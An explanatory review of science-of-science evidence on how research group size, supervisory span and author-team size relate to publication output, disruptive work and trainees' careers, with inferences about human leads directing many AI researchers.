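# Research group size, supervision and disruptive science: the evidence and what it implies for human leads of large AI research teams

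## Groups, teams and leads: what the studies count

How a research group's output depends on its size is a long-standing question in the science of science, the field that studies research using data on papers, citations, grants and careers. Estimates go back at least to the 1970s. Most concern university laboratories in which one scientist, the principal investigator or PI, sets the direction, is responsible for the funding and supervises a few students and postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after the doctorate). Related studies measure team size by the number of authors on each paper and examine whether small and large teams do different kinds of science.

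AI companies are building systems that carry out research tasks, and one person may soon direct more AI researchers (running instances of a model at work on such tasks) than any PI has ever had on staff. Both literatures bear on whether this person, the human lead, would get ten times the science from ten times the researchers or much less, and whether it would be the same kind of science. The nearest evidence comes from human labs, and AI teams may work differently, so anything this evidence implies about AI teams is an inference. "Size" also means different things in different studies, so one has to know what each study counted before drawing that inference.

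### Four things called size

A research group, or lab, is a PI and the postdocs, students, technicians and other staff who work under that PI. An author team is the set of people who sign one paper. Span is the number of researchers one person directly supervises. Field size is the number of people across all labs who work on the same subject.

A lab with a PI and nine members has a group size of ten. If they write papers in threes, the author team size is three, and if the PI meets each member every week, the PI's span is nine. If the PI then asks three postdocs to supervise two students each, the span drops to three, but the group and author team stay the same size. If the PI hires ten more people who also write in threes, the group doubles and the author team doesn't change. If all ten original people instead sign every paper, the author team grows to ten and the group stays the same size.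 Forty other labs could also start working on the same problem without changing any of these numbers.

Group size and the number of authors on a paper also differ in real data. For *Research groups*, Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015) collected staff numbers by email from 398 PIs in British biology departments. The average group had 7.3 people, including the PI, but the average paper had 9.3 authors, since collaborators from other labs sign too. The PI was first or last in the author list, where biologists usually put the lead scientist, on only about half of the papers. A count of a lab's papers therefore includes work that other labs did.

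Some studies of group size infer membership from publications instead of counting staff. *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities* (Zhang, Wapman and colleagues, 2022) covers 78,802 American faculty members and defines each group as the co-authors at the same address who did not hold faculty posts. This method leaves out students who have not yet published, whom Cook and colleagues count. Because a lab must publish papers to have any members under this definition, some correlation between size and output comes from the definition itself.

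Neither staff lists nor author lists record a lead's span of supervision, or who met whom and how often. This gap matters because a human lead of many AI researchers would run short of attention.

Field size matters because of crowding. *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (Jones, 2008) includes this effect in a model of how inventors choose what to learn. In the model, inventors who share a specialty partly duplicate one another, so each has new ideas at a lower rate as the specialty grows, and the loss follows a power between zero and one. If the power were one half, four times as many specialists would each have half as many new ideas, and the specialty as a whole would have only twice as many. Even perfect management would not remove this loss, so by analogy a thousand AI researchers on one question could crowd one another even if their lead's attention were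 unlimited.

### Output per member, marginal output and elasticity

Output per member is a group's total output divided by its headcount, including the leader. Marginal output is the extra output that comes with one more member. Elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when group size rises by one per cent. Doubling a group doubles its output if the elasticity is one and less than doubles it if the elasticity is below one, which economists call diminishing returns.

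A group's total output can rise while its output per member falls. For example, if a PI working alone would write ten papers in five years and each additional member added two, a second member would raise the total to 12 but lower the average to six per person.

| Headcount, PI included | Papers in five years | Output per member | Marginal output | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0.20 |
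| 2 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 18 | 3.6 | 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 28 | 2.8 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 48 | 2.4 | 2 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 208 | 2.08 | 2 | 0.96 |

Output per member falls by almost four fifths because the PI's ten papers are divided among more people, even though the hundredth member adds as many papers as the second. Someone who saw only the third column would conclude that large labs waste people. The example is close to the real data. Cook and colleagues fitted a straight line to their British labs and got 10.1 papers plus 1.9 for each member besides the PI.

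Elasticity is marginal output divided by output per member (2 over 2.8 gives the 0.71 in the table), so in this lab it rises towards one as the PI's share shrinks. Many studies treat elasticity as the same at every size. They regress the logarithm of output on the logarithm of size, which assumes that output equals a constant times size raised to some power. The slope they report is that power, which is also the elasticity.

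The choice of curve makes little difference for ordinary labs but an enormous one for much larger groups. A second lab that also writes 28 papers with ten people, but has an elasticity of 0.5 throughout, would gain about 1.4 papers from its eleventh member and about 0.4 from its 101st. At twenty people, the first lab would write 48 papers and the second 40, a gap that ordinary differences between labs could easily hide. At a thousand people, they would write 2,008 and 280. The largest group in the British data had 31 people, so a forecast for a human lead with a thousand AI researchers depends heavily on a part of the curve that such data don't cover.

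### Why author teams have grown

Author teams grew in 170 of 171 fields of science and engineering and in all 54 fields of social science over the second half of the twentieth century, according to a count cited by Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013) in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* Even in mathematics, the share of papers with more than one author rose from 19% to 57%. Physics changed most among the disciplines in *Synergy, not size* (2025), from 1.66 authors per paper in 1960 to 7.95 in 2020, while teams in the humanities grew little or shrank. Means exaggerate the growth because a few papers have very many authors. In *Curbing the Ramifications of Authorship Abuse in Science* (2025), the mean rose from about four authors to about eight between 1991 and 2024, while the median rose only from three to five.

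Author counts have mostly kept rising since generative AI arrived. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reports that they continued to grow after 2022 in computer science and mathematics, and that growth sped up in computer science papers from Asia. *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (2026) reports an exception in the journal PLOS ONE, where author counts fell from 6.54 in 2022 to 6.06 in 2025 on papers whose first authors were not native English speakers, but stayed at 6.61 on papers with native-speaking first authors.

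Jones explains the long rise by the growing amount a newcomer has to learn. Each generation must first absorb what the previous ones found out. A newcomer can respond by studying longer or by mastering a narrower slice, and people with narrow slices need one another. In his model, the time an education takes depends on the breadth of a person's expertise multiplied by the depth of knowledge in the field, so the same years of study cover less breadth as depth increases. His example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and Stan Mazor helped to develop it, but neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin, who did.

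Jones's evidence comes mainly from American patents. Between 1975 and the end of the century, the average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Solo inventors switched technological area less often over time, and the age at first invention rose by about two thirds of a year per decade. Teams were also larger where a patent rested on a bigger tree of earlier patents; drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors and amusement devices 1.41. Age at first invention, however, hardly differed between areas. Jones explains this by people's choice of which area to enter. If an area with more to learn demanded many more years of study for the same expected income, fewer people would enter it, so inventors there specialise more narrowly and work in bigger teams instead.

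Agrawal and colleagues list other possible explanations for trends like these, including cheaper communication, costly shared equipment, a wish to spread the risk of failed projects, and changing norms, with people once thanked in the acknowledgements now named as authors. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) adds gift authorship, the naming of people who contributed little, which would make author counts a poor guide to how many people did the work.

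Agrawal and colleagues used the collapse of the Soviet Union to isolate Jones's mechanism. Soviet mathematicians had worked in near isolation and were far ahead in some subfields, such as partial differential equations, and much less so in others. When their results reached the West around 1990, mathematicians in the Soviet-rich subfields suddenly had more to master. The average author team outside the USSR grew from 1.34 to 1.78 people in those subfields and from 1.26 to 1.55 in the Soviet-poor ones, comparing the twenty years before with the twenty years after. With controls, teams grew 8% more in the Soviet-rich subfields. Mathematicians in those subfields also specialised more. The pattern held in Japanese journals, although Japan had no large influx of Soviet mathematicians who might have increased competition for jobs.

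This is good evidence that more knowledge leads to larger teams, but weaker evidence that knowledge accounts for most of the trend, since teams in the Soviet-poor subfields grew by 23% without any comparable shock. If Jones is right even in part, human teams are large partly because one person cannot know enough, and that reason may apply less to AI researchers, which can each start from the same broad training.

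### Size as a result of success

The Soviet study is unusual because it uses something close to an experiment. Almost all the other studies observe existing labs and teams, where nobody assigns students to PIs at random. This matters because good scientists attract members and money, so group size is related to quality.

Suppose one PI would write thirty papers in five years with or without help, and another would write ten. The first attracts ten group members because of the stronger record, and the second attracts two. Even if the members contributed nothing, a comparison of the two labs would show twenty extra papers for eight extra people, or 2.5 papers per extra member.

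*Revisiting size effects in higher education research productivity* (2018) covers 183 university research fields. In 59 of them, any link between group size and average productivity might reflect differences in researcher quality between groups of different sizes. In the other 124, researcher quality was fairly even across size classes, so returns to size are the more likely source of any difference in productivity.

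Researchers who win funding also tend to win more of it later, and sometimes the early win was partly luck. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, compared applicants who fell just above and just below a funding line with near-identical review scores. Over the next eight years, those just above the line received more than twice as much funding as those just below it. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison across fourteen programmes run by six funders and found a much smaller effect. Among all applicants, 26% of those who won an early grant later won a later-career one, against 15% of those who had not. Close to the line the figures were 20% and 18%, so most of the raw gap came from differences between the applicants. The rest arose mainly because early winners applied again more often.

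Group size also seems to depend partly on where a PI works. In disciplines where faculty normally publish with a group, Zhang and colleagues counted 4.2 times as many funded junior researchers per faculty member at the most prestigious tenth of universities as at the least prestigious tenth. They then matched faculty who changed university in mid-career. Three to four years after the move, those who went where funded junior researchers were more plentiful had 0.9 (± 0.4) more group members than those who went where such researchers were scarcer. But richer universities may recruit people who are already about to expand their groups, and matching on recorded characteristics cannot fully remove this bias.

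The usual remedy is a fixed-effects comparison, which measures whether each scientist's output departs from their own baseline when their group or team is larger than usual. This removes the influence of whatever stays constant in a person, such as lasting ability or early training. If the stronger PI in the example had once had two members and later ten, and had written thirty papers each time, the comparison would correctly show zero extra papers per added member.

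Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, tested whether smaller author teams write more disruptive papers, meaning papers that later authors cite without also citing the earlier work they build on. They compared papers by the same author and controlled for about a hundred variables describing the content of each title and abstract. Nearly two thirds of the association between smaller teams and disruption remained among papers by the same author, while the rest appeared only between different scientists.

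Comparing papers by the same scientist rules out the simplest explanation, that scientists who prefer small teams also tend to do disruptive work. But the research question may still determine the team size. The same person may write a speculative paper alone and bring in nine colleagues for a large experiment, and a title and abstract show only some of that difference. Roles also change over a career, and someone may be a student on one paper and head of the lab on the next. In studies of labs, a promising result one year can bring a grant and new members the next, which can make it look as if the lab improved because it grew. A personal baseline also does not correct an outcome measure that shifts with team size for reasons unrelated to what it is meant to measure. And the comparison covers only sizes at which somebody has worked. A lab that grew from five members to fifteen can be used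 to estimate the effect over that range, but not at a thousand.

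## Output per member as a research group grows

Cook and colleagues' survey of British biology labs is the most direct evidence on how output varies with staff numbers. In October 2012 and October 2013 they emailed 2,849 academics and asked how many postdocs, PhD students, technicians and other staff each had on that day, counting part-timers as fractions. The sample was the 398 PIs, about 14% of those emailed, who replied and had stayed at the same university for five years. Cook and colleagues then collected each PI's papers from those five years. They compared labs of different sizes and did not follow any lab as it grew.

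The average PI had 3.0 PhD students, 2.1 postdocs, 0.5 technicians and 0.7 other staff, and was an author on 22 papers in five years, with individual totals ranging from 0 to 177. Larger labs published more, but the elasticity was only 0.57, so a lab twice the size published about 48% more papers. Group size explained less than 20% of the variance in papers, and labs of the same size differed a great deal in output.

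PIs also co-author papers that other labs lead, so Cook and colleagues repeated the analysis using only papers on which the PI was first or last author. The average dropped to 11.6 papers, and the elasticity hardly changed, at 0.56.

There is little sign that large labs make up for publishing fewer papers per person by writing better ones. Citations per paper rose with group size with an elasticity of 0.12, and journal impact factor (roughly, how often a journal's articles get cited) with an elasticity of 0.10. Group size explained about 2% of the variance in each. A lab twice the size therefore got about 9% more citations per paper. It also published 48% more papers, so its total citations were only about 60% higher.

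### The straight-line fit

Cook and colleagues considered two explanations for an elasticity below one. Larger groups might be less efficient, so that each person gets less done. Alternatively, the PI might contribute more than anyone else, and since a lab normally has one PI, that contribution is averaged over more people as the lab grows.

To separate these, they went back to the raw counts, took the PI out of the headcount and fitted a straight line:

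papers in five years = 10.1 + 1.9 × (members other than the PI)

If larger labs were less efficient, the line should bend downwards. Adding a squared term, which allows a bend, raised the log-likelihood (a measure of how well a curve fits the data) by only 0.54, from −2,927.89 to −2,927.35. A rise of about 1.9 is needed to reach the usual standard of significance. The best-fitting curve of a type that can level off was also almost straight over the range of the data. At 30 members it gives 64 papers, compared with 67 for the straight line, although it would eventually flatten out at about 313 papers.

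On the straight line, output per head splits into the PI's 10.1 papers shared among everyone and the members' 1.9 each:

| Headcount, PI included | Papers in five years | Papers per head | Part from the PI's 10.1 | Part from the members' 1.9 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 17.7 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 27.2 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 31 | 67.1 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 1.8 |

The fall in papers per head comes entirely from the PI's part. The members' part rises towards 1.9 because the PI is a smaller fraction of the headcount. (The parts may not add up exactly because of rounding.)

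The line and the constant elasticity of 0.57 describe much the same data. On the line, the elasticity rises with group size and is 0.63 at the average size. Most of the labs had fewer than ten people, so a single elasticity for all of them comes out close to that. The two differ more for larger labs. Growing from ten people to 31 raises output by 147% on the line, but by only 91% with the constant elasticity.

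A reason to prefer the straight-line model is that, to take logarithms, Cook and colleagues had to add 1 to every paper count, since one PI had published nothing. A referee whose report appears in PeerJ's *Review History* thought that this step biased the estimate and that readers should treat the diminishing returns with caution. The referee found the straight-line model "much more appropriate". Without that PI, and without adding 1 to the counts, the elasticity was 0.62, so the bias is probably small. But the support for a straight line is also weaker than it looks, because with few large labs and so much variation among labs of the same size, a moderate bend could easily go unnoticed.

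### What a falling average establishes

A country with ten PIs and ninety other researchers, whose labs all fell on this line, would produce 272 papers in five years however it distributed the ninety. Ten labs of ten people would produce as many papers as one lab of 91 and nine PIs working alone, even though the large lab would produce far fewer papers per person than the lone PIs. An eleventh PI, however, would add ten papers.

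A falling average therefore shows that output also depends on something that grows more slowly than headcount, but it doesn't prove waste. That other factor is most obviously the PI, but it could also be the lab's equipment, reputation or outside collaborators. The PI was in the middle of the author list on half of the papers in the British data, so other labs' staff may have done most of the work on some of the ten papers attributed to the PI.

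David Currie, an ecologist who refereed the paper, objected to reading the line as a measure of what each person produces. The data include PIs on their own and PIs with postdocs, but no postdocs without a PI, so the 1.9 is the difference in output between labs that differ by one member. Currie pointed out that a PI's own work might shrink as the lab grows. If each new member writes three papers but takes up time in which the PI would have written 1.1, the lab gains 1.9 papers per member, and a PI with nine members writes almost none of their original ten. The fitted line would be the same if each member wrote 1.9 papers and the PI went on writing ten.

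Cook and colleagues accept this limit, writing that they can't say anything about the PI's contribution in larger groups because it may decline as the group grows. "The PI contributes ten papers" therefore describes very small labs. For a lab of thirty, the line can be used to estimate total output, but not how much of it depends on the PI.

Currie also pointed out that the fitted line doesn't bend upwards, as it would if people in a large lab made one another more productive. He thought this was perhaps one of the most important results, because it suggests that concentrating money in individual labs has no advantage.

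### When a larger lab gives more papers for the money

PIs cost more than students, so a funder would want to know the number of papers per unit of money rather than per head, and the straight line gives a simple answer.

Suppose a PI costs one unit of money and each member costs a fraction *c* of that. A PI alone writes 10.1 papers per unit, and each member adds 1.9 papers for *c* units, or 1.9/*c* papers per unit. Adding a member raises the lab's papers per unit of money only if 1.9/*c* is more than 10.1, so *c* must be below 1.9/10.1, or about 19%. This threshold is the same at every lab size, because each added member moves the lab's average closer to 1.9/*c*.

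If a PI costs one unit and each other member costs 0.1, a lab of ten costs 1.9 units and writes 14.3 papers per unit, compared with 10.1 for the PI alone. If each other member costs 0.5 units, the same lab costs 5.5 units and writes 4.9 papers per unit.

Cook and colleagues found almost the same threshold with a different method. They regressed the logarithm of papers on the logarithm of cost for different assumed wages. When members cost 20% as much as a PI, the slope was 1.0, meaning output rose in proportion to cost. At 10%, the slope was 1.5. They thought it unlikely that a British PI costs more than five times as much as the average postdoc or student, and concluded that money would produce more papers if it went to more PIs with small groups.

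Cook and colleagues add that hiring more PIs would probably lower the average quality of PIs. The line can be used to estimate how much this matters. If a member costs half as much as a PI, the money for one new PI could instead hire two members, who would add 3.8 papers. A new PI who produced only 40% of the usual ten papers would add four, so a much weaker PI could still be the better hire, though this calculation counts only papers. Cook and colleagues also note that some kinds of science may need a large group, whatever the cost per paper.

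The 19% is imprecise, and two sources of error push it in opposite directions. The survey counted papers from all five years but recorded staff on only one day at the end, so the headcount is a noisy measure of how many people did the work. That noise makes the fitted line too flat and its starting point too high. But successful PIs also attract members, and most of the papers came before the headcount, so part of the 1.9 may reflect past success and not the members' work. Any fitted line has to pass close to the average lab, which has 6.3 members and 22 papers. If the true gain per member were 2.4, the PI's part would be about 7 papers and the threshold about 35%. If the true gain were 1.4, the PI's part would be about 13 papers and the threshold about 11%. An AI researcher that cost one or two per cent as much as its human lead would easily meet even the lower threshold, if the line held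 for AI teams at all.

The threshold also depends on who the members are. In the British data, each postdoc was associated with 3.5 more papers over five years, each PhD student with 1.5 and each of the other researchers with 2.0, while technicians had no significant association with the number of papers. If the PI's own contribution stays near ten papers, a postdoc would pay for themselves if they cost up to about a third as much as a PI, and a student only if they cost up to about 15% as much.

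These figures measure members' contributions only by number of papers. *Bringing the lab back in* (Conti and Liu, 2015) used complete staff lists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's biology department for 1966 to 2000. Postdocs again accounted for the large majority of papers. But graduate students contributed as much to breakthrough papers as postdocs with their own outside funding, and technicians were important for breakthroughs although they added little to the total number of papers. A lab that hired by papers per pound would therefore undervalue graduate students and technicians.

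### Other countries and other ways of counting

Brandt and Schubert (2013), in *Is the university model an organizational necessity?*, studied German university groups in four fields, treating each professor's chair as one group. They measured group size as the number of researchers multiplied by the share of their time spent on research. The average size was 4.1. They controlled for factors including the university's size and teaching load and the professor's seniority. The elasticity of publications with respect to group size was 0.55 in nanotechnology, 0.45 in biotechnology, 0.33 in economics and 0.30 in astrophysics, where there were only about 25 groups. All four were significantly below one, meaning that publications rose less than proportionally with group size.

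They attribute this to the growing burden of communication and coordination. But their model assumes the same elasticity at every size, so it can't separate the effect of that burden from the effect of spreading a professor's contribution over more people. The British line has an elasticity of 0.49 at a headcount of 4.1, between their figures for biotechnology and nanotechnology. The two studies measured size differently, so the match may be partly luck, but it means that a large contribution from the professor could produce the German results without any loss of efficiency.

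Brandt and Schubert also found that groups of the same size published more at larger universities. In biotechnology, a group at a university with twice the staff published about 46% more. They suggest shared facilities and contact with people who know different things as possible reasons, and conclude that the usual arrangement of many small groups inside one large university is efficient. A group may therefore get some benefits of scale from the institution around it, without taking up more of its leader's time.

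Cook and colleagues report that earlier studies in France and Mexico also found diminishing returns. Carayol and Matt conducted the French study, which covered 80 laboratories at one university in Strasbourg. Cohen's study of three biomedical institutions and Seglen and Aksnes's study of Norwegian microbiologists found constant returns. In both, the number of papers rose in a straight line with group size, starting at or near zero, which would mean that a PI adds about as much as any other member. Cook and colleagues suspect that Cohen had too little data to detect a higher starting point. Currie asked in his report whether Cohen had forced the line through zero. If he had, output per member would be constant whatever the data showed.

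Studies that count co-authors instead of staff tend to match the lower elasticities. *Persistence and Uncertainty in the Academic Career* (2012) relates a scientist's yearly papers to the number of co-authors that year and finds an elasticity of 0.68 among star scientists and 0.51 to 0.52 in two other groups. The paper attributes the elasticities below one to the work of managing large collaborations, and the stars' higher figure to management skill. The elasticities don't establish either explanation. A scientist who would publish something without co-authors will also show an elasticity below one, and star scientists may have more capable collaborators.

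*Rate of publication hastens, but number of publications slows academic promotion* fits a curve with a maximum to professors' publications against group size and puts the peak above six people. But only 4% to 5% of assistant and associate professors and 9% to 10% of full professors worked in groups that large, and the curve explained at most six percentage points more of the variance than a straight line did. A curve of this kind must have a maximum somewhere, so a peak beyond nearly all the data is weak evidence that large groups do worse.

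Hernandez-Villafuerte, Sussex and colleagues (2017), in *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research*, collected 51 papers on scale, some of which covered other sciences as well. Their count shows how little agreement there is about individual labs:

| Finding | PI (6 papers) | Research team (13) | University or institute (21) | All levels (51) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
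| Larger is more productive | 1 | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| Larger is less productive | 2 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Size makes no difference | 1 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Productivity rises, then falls | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Differs by circumstance | 0 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Unclear | 2 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

The last column also includes departments and other units. The evidence on teams is evenly split. Whole universities more often seem to gain from size, which fits the German result.

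A count like this weights weak and strong studies equally, and the reviewers say they had no feasible way to assess each paper's strengths and weaknesses. The studies also measured different things. Twenty-six used publications as the output, while eleven used grants and other outside funding, which are an input. A study of American universities by Adams and Griliches found diseconomies of scale in publications and economies of scale in citations. The choice of denominator can also reverse a result. On the British line, labs whose members cost less than 19% of a PI would become less productive per head but more productive per pound as they grew, so two studies of the same labs could reach opposite conclusions about economies of scale.

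Papers that report a peak differ widely on the group size at which it occurs. According to the review, Kretschmer found that diseconomies might set in above 6 to 12 members. Kenna and Berche put the upper limit at about 11 in economics and statistics, 21 in biology and 41 in medical sciences, and suggested that additional members beyond it hinder meaningful communication. They measured research quality, as graded by British assessment panels, so their result doesn't contradict a linear rise in paper counts. If they are right, a lab of fifty could keep adding 1.9 papers per member while the quality of its work fell. The weak link between size and citations in the British labs doesn't indicate such a decline, but the largest of those labs had 31 people, and most had far fewer than 21.

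### Returns to grant money

Some studies measure a lab's size by its funding instead of its headcount. Jeremy Berg, a former director at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), compared labs by how much NIH funding they received. The number of papers and the typical impact factor of the journals both rose with funding up to about $750,000 a year and then declined. The NIH later began giving grant applications from well-funded labs an extra review.

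Cook and colleagues object that Berg presented no statistical evidence for a maximum. In their reading, labs with little money were relatively productive, and funding explained little of the difference between labs. A straight line through Berg's data starts well above zero, as their own line does. Part of that starting height may come from money that Berg didn't count. If a lab with a small NIH grant also has other funders, its papers would make the first NIH dollars look unusually productive.

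A Canadian study by Fortin and Currie similarly found that papers and citations rose with a researcher's funding, but weakly and less than proportionally. According to the 2017 review, Heale and colleagues also found diminishing returns to funding among individual biomedical PIs, and concluded that a fairly stable network of outside collaborators was key to high productivity.

The pharmacologist Henry Bourne drew on Berg's and Fortin and Currie's work in *A recipe for mediocrity and disaster, in five axioms* (2013), an essay against the belief that bigger is always better. He suspects that output per scientist starts to fall above a certain lab size. His example comes from a whole institution, where he met two scientists in the same building who were doing the same experiment and didn't know each other's names. If both labs published, the studies above would count two papers and miss the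 duplicated work.

### Funded labour at American universities

Zhang and colleagues appear to disagree with this. They expect a sustained increase in the number of researchers, in one group or a whole university, to raise output proportionally. Their evidence is a comparison between fields. Faculty wrote 1.92 papers a year in the 12 disciplines where they normally publish with their group, compared with 1.05 in the 13 where they don't. Faculty in both sets of disciplines wrote almost the same number of papers without group members, 0.74 and 0.78 a year, so the whole difference came from papers with group members.

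This resembles the British line, with a fairly steady amount of work that doesn't involve the group and additional papers as the group grows. The number of papers written with members may then be proportional to the number of members even though the total isn't. Cook and colleagues call this diminishing returns because they look at the total.

Zhang and colleagues also found that group members were about equally productive at universities of different prestige. A member's output rose by only 0.0075 papers a year from one tenth of the prestige ranking to the next, although groups at prestigious universities are much larger. Members of large groups might be expected to publish less if those groups were inefficient, but equal output per member can hide a loss. A paper with four group members on it counts once for the PI and once for each of the four. If larger groups put more members on each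 paper, each member's count could hold steady while the group produced fewer papers per person.

More funded labour in a department was associated with more last-author papers per faculty member, but not with more first-author papers. Somebody else had therefore led most of the additional papers day to day, with the PI supervising. Zhang and colleagues counted publications without judging their merit, so their data can't show whether a PI with many such papers gave each one as much thought as a PI with few.

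## What a supervisor contributes, and what happens when attention is shared

How much thought a busy PI can give each paper depends on what supervision involves and how long it takes. Supervision has roughly four parts: choosing problems, correcting work in progress, teaching judgement, and supplying money and reputation. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* divides it more coarsely, into the skills and concepts a trainee learns and the benefit of joining the mentor's network. Hardly anyone has measured these parts separately. Sarabipour, Macklin and Niemi note in *Improving academic mentorship practices* that little information exists on the support researchers receive. The following account of which parts each member gets less of as a group grows therefore relies mostly on reasoning about how a PI spends time.

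As a group grows, help correcting work in progress probably declines fastest for each member. This includes reading drafts, spotting a missing control, or telling a student to stop. A PI with 20 hours a week for this can give five hours to each of four members or half an hour to each of forty, and advice about one person's failed experiment rarely helps someone on a different project.

Choosing problems is easier to share, because a good question can occupy one student or ten. But if a group grows by adding separate projects, each one needs its own question, and the PI either finds them all or leaves some to the members. Letting members choose may do no harm. Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Exaptation*, compared the research topics of mentors and their trainees in half a million mentorship records. The most-cited trainees usually combined their mentor's topics with new ones, and those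 who diverged moderately from their mentor had the highest long-term impact. The comparison covers only scientists with at least 20 papers, so it can't show how often a new direction ended a career early.

Judgement means knowing which results to distrust and which questions are worth a year's work. Trainees learn it partly by watching the PI make decisions. This takes the PI's time, but ten people can watch at one group meeting, and postdocs can teach it too. Roberta Sinatra, who studies scientific careers, is quoted in Chemistry World interpreting a Northwestern University study of mentors and their protégés as a sign of "hidden know-how" that mentors pass on. But she pointed out that the study left out trainees who never published or who quit early.

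Members of a larger group don't necessarily get less funding or benefit less from the PI's reputation. Groups have often grown because their PI raises more money, and a well-known PI can add their name to another paper with little effort. Recommendations are harder to share, since a PI can't convincingly call ten people the best candidate for the same job. *Birth of prominent scientists* estimates that newcomers who started out with a highly productive scientist were about 2.5 times as likely to become highly productive themselves. The estimate was almost as high for newcomers whose early collaborator merely belonged to a highly productive group. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the group environment rather than the lead's time, although productive groups may also be better at picking promising newcomers.

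### Careers after big and small groups

The largest study of group size and trainees' careers is *Academic mentees thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025). An earlier version, *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2022), describes the method in detail. The researchers linked records of who trained whom from the Academic Family Tree, a website that volunteers fill in, to a database of publications. The 2022 version covers 350,733 mentor–trainee pairs and 309,654 scientists in chemistry, physics and neuroscience, with 9.2 million papers. The published version covers more than 1.5 million researchers, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Larger research groups can hamper academic survival* (2025).

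For each trainee, Xing and colleagues counted the people whom the same mentor trained and who graduated within five years before or after, including the trainee. They then ranked trainees who graduated in the same year by this count, and classed the top quarter as trained in "big" groups and the bottom quarter in "small" ones, so the thresholds rose as groups grew. The count differs from the number of people in the lab at any one time. A lab that trained 12 people over ten years, each for four years, would have had about five trainees at once, and the count excludes technicians and permanent staff.

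A trainee "survived" if they trained at least one person of their own within 25 years of graduating. The main analysis therefore includes only people who graduated by 1995, and a productive staff scientist who never had trainees counts as a dropout. Xing and colleagues got similar results when they defined survival by a person's publications ten years after graduation.

Trainees from big groups have survived less often than those from small groups since the 1940s in chemistry and the 1950s in the other two fields. Accounts differ on the size of the gap. The 2022 version reports that survival in the 1990s was 30% to 40% lower for big groups. Physics World's *Early-career researchers in large research groups are more likely to leave academia* gives survival rates for physics in 1990 of 61% for small groups and 33% for big ones, a difference of 28 percentage points, or 46% in relative terms.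 The news site Slashdot reports that the published version found survival 38% to 48% lower for big groups between the 1980s and 1995.

Among survivors, however, those from big groups had more citations a year and more trainees of their own, and they were overrepresented among the most-cited scientists. That overrepresentation has shrunk over the decades in two of the fields, from 35% above expectation to 16% in chemistry and from 38% to 18% in physics. When those who left are also counted, trainees from small groups had more citations a year in all three fields, and more trainees of their own in physics and neuroscience. Whether big groups look better depends on whether those who left are counted, which may be why "thrive" moved from the small groups to the big ones between the two titles.

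Stricter selection in big groups could produce this reversal even if big and small groups trained people equally well. Suppose each group has ten trainees who would earn 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1 citation a year if they stayed in science. The small group keeps the best six, who average 7.5, and the big group keeps the best three, who average 9. If those who left count as zero, the average over all ten is 4.5 in the small group and 2.7 in the big group.

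But a filter can only remove people, so it can't fully explain the results in chemistry and physics. Among people who graduated in those fields between 1990 and 1995, those from big groups were more likely to go on to train more than about five people, even counting those who left. They may have been stronger recruits, had better training, benefited from their mentor's name or learned how to run a big lab. In neuroscience, people from small groups were slightly more likely to train more than any given number of people, so a filter alone could explain the data there.

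### Attention or selection

Xing and colleagues attribute the lower survival to limited attention from mentors. They argue that a mentor with many trainees and many papers has less time for each person, and that trainees who get little supervision leave. They cite two findings as support, besides group size itself.

The study matched trainees from big and small groups who were similar in other recorded respects, such as early publications and the mentor's career stage, and then ran regressions on the matched sample. Training in a big group was the strongest predictor of not surviving, but trainees whose mentors published more papers a year were also less likely to survive. In big groups, survivors had written more papers with their mentors during training than dropouts had. In small groups there was no noticeable difference, as one would expect if mentors there divided their time more evenly.

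The rival explanation is that big groups select more harshly. A mentor with 15 trainees may expect to back three of them for academic posts, and may write papers with whoever looks most promising by the second year. Those trainees would stay in academia more often even if the mentor's help made no difference. In a small group, the mentor has fewer people to choose from and writes with all of them. The co-authorship finding fits both explanations. Both may be true, since giving more time to promising students is a way of selecting them.

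The regressions can't settle this, because nobody recorded how much time mentors spent with their trainees. The regressions also control for the trainee's publications in the first five years, which good supervision would raise, so they may remove part of the effect of supervision. But highly productive mentors may also attract trainees with different plans. A better test would use an event that takes up a mentor's time without changing who is in the lab, such as an unexpected term as head of department.

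Missing records in the family tree could also bias the comparison. Someone who now runs a lab has more reason to appear on a genealogy website than someone who left for industry. If a mentor trained ten people and volunteers entered only the two who became professors, the data would show a small group in which everyone stayed in academia. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that missing records could distort group size, but they think their controls reduce the problem and note that earlier users of the data found no obvious bias. Any such bias would still push the result in the direction they report, and matching on the mentor's publications and citations wouldn't fully remove it.

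*Larger teams in academic research worsen career prospects, study finds* (2024) reports that early-career researchers do worse as the average team grows. The cause may lie outside the lab rather than in a mentor's lack of time. In Research Professional News' *Study finds that as the average team size grows, outcomes for early career researchers decline*, the biologist William Martin says that papers with many authors dilute each person's contribution. If employers can't tell what an author did, they have little reason to hire that person, however well the PI supervised them.

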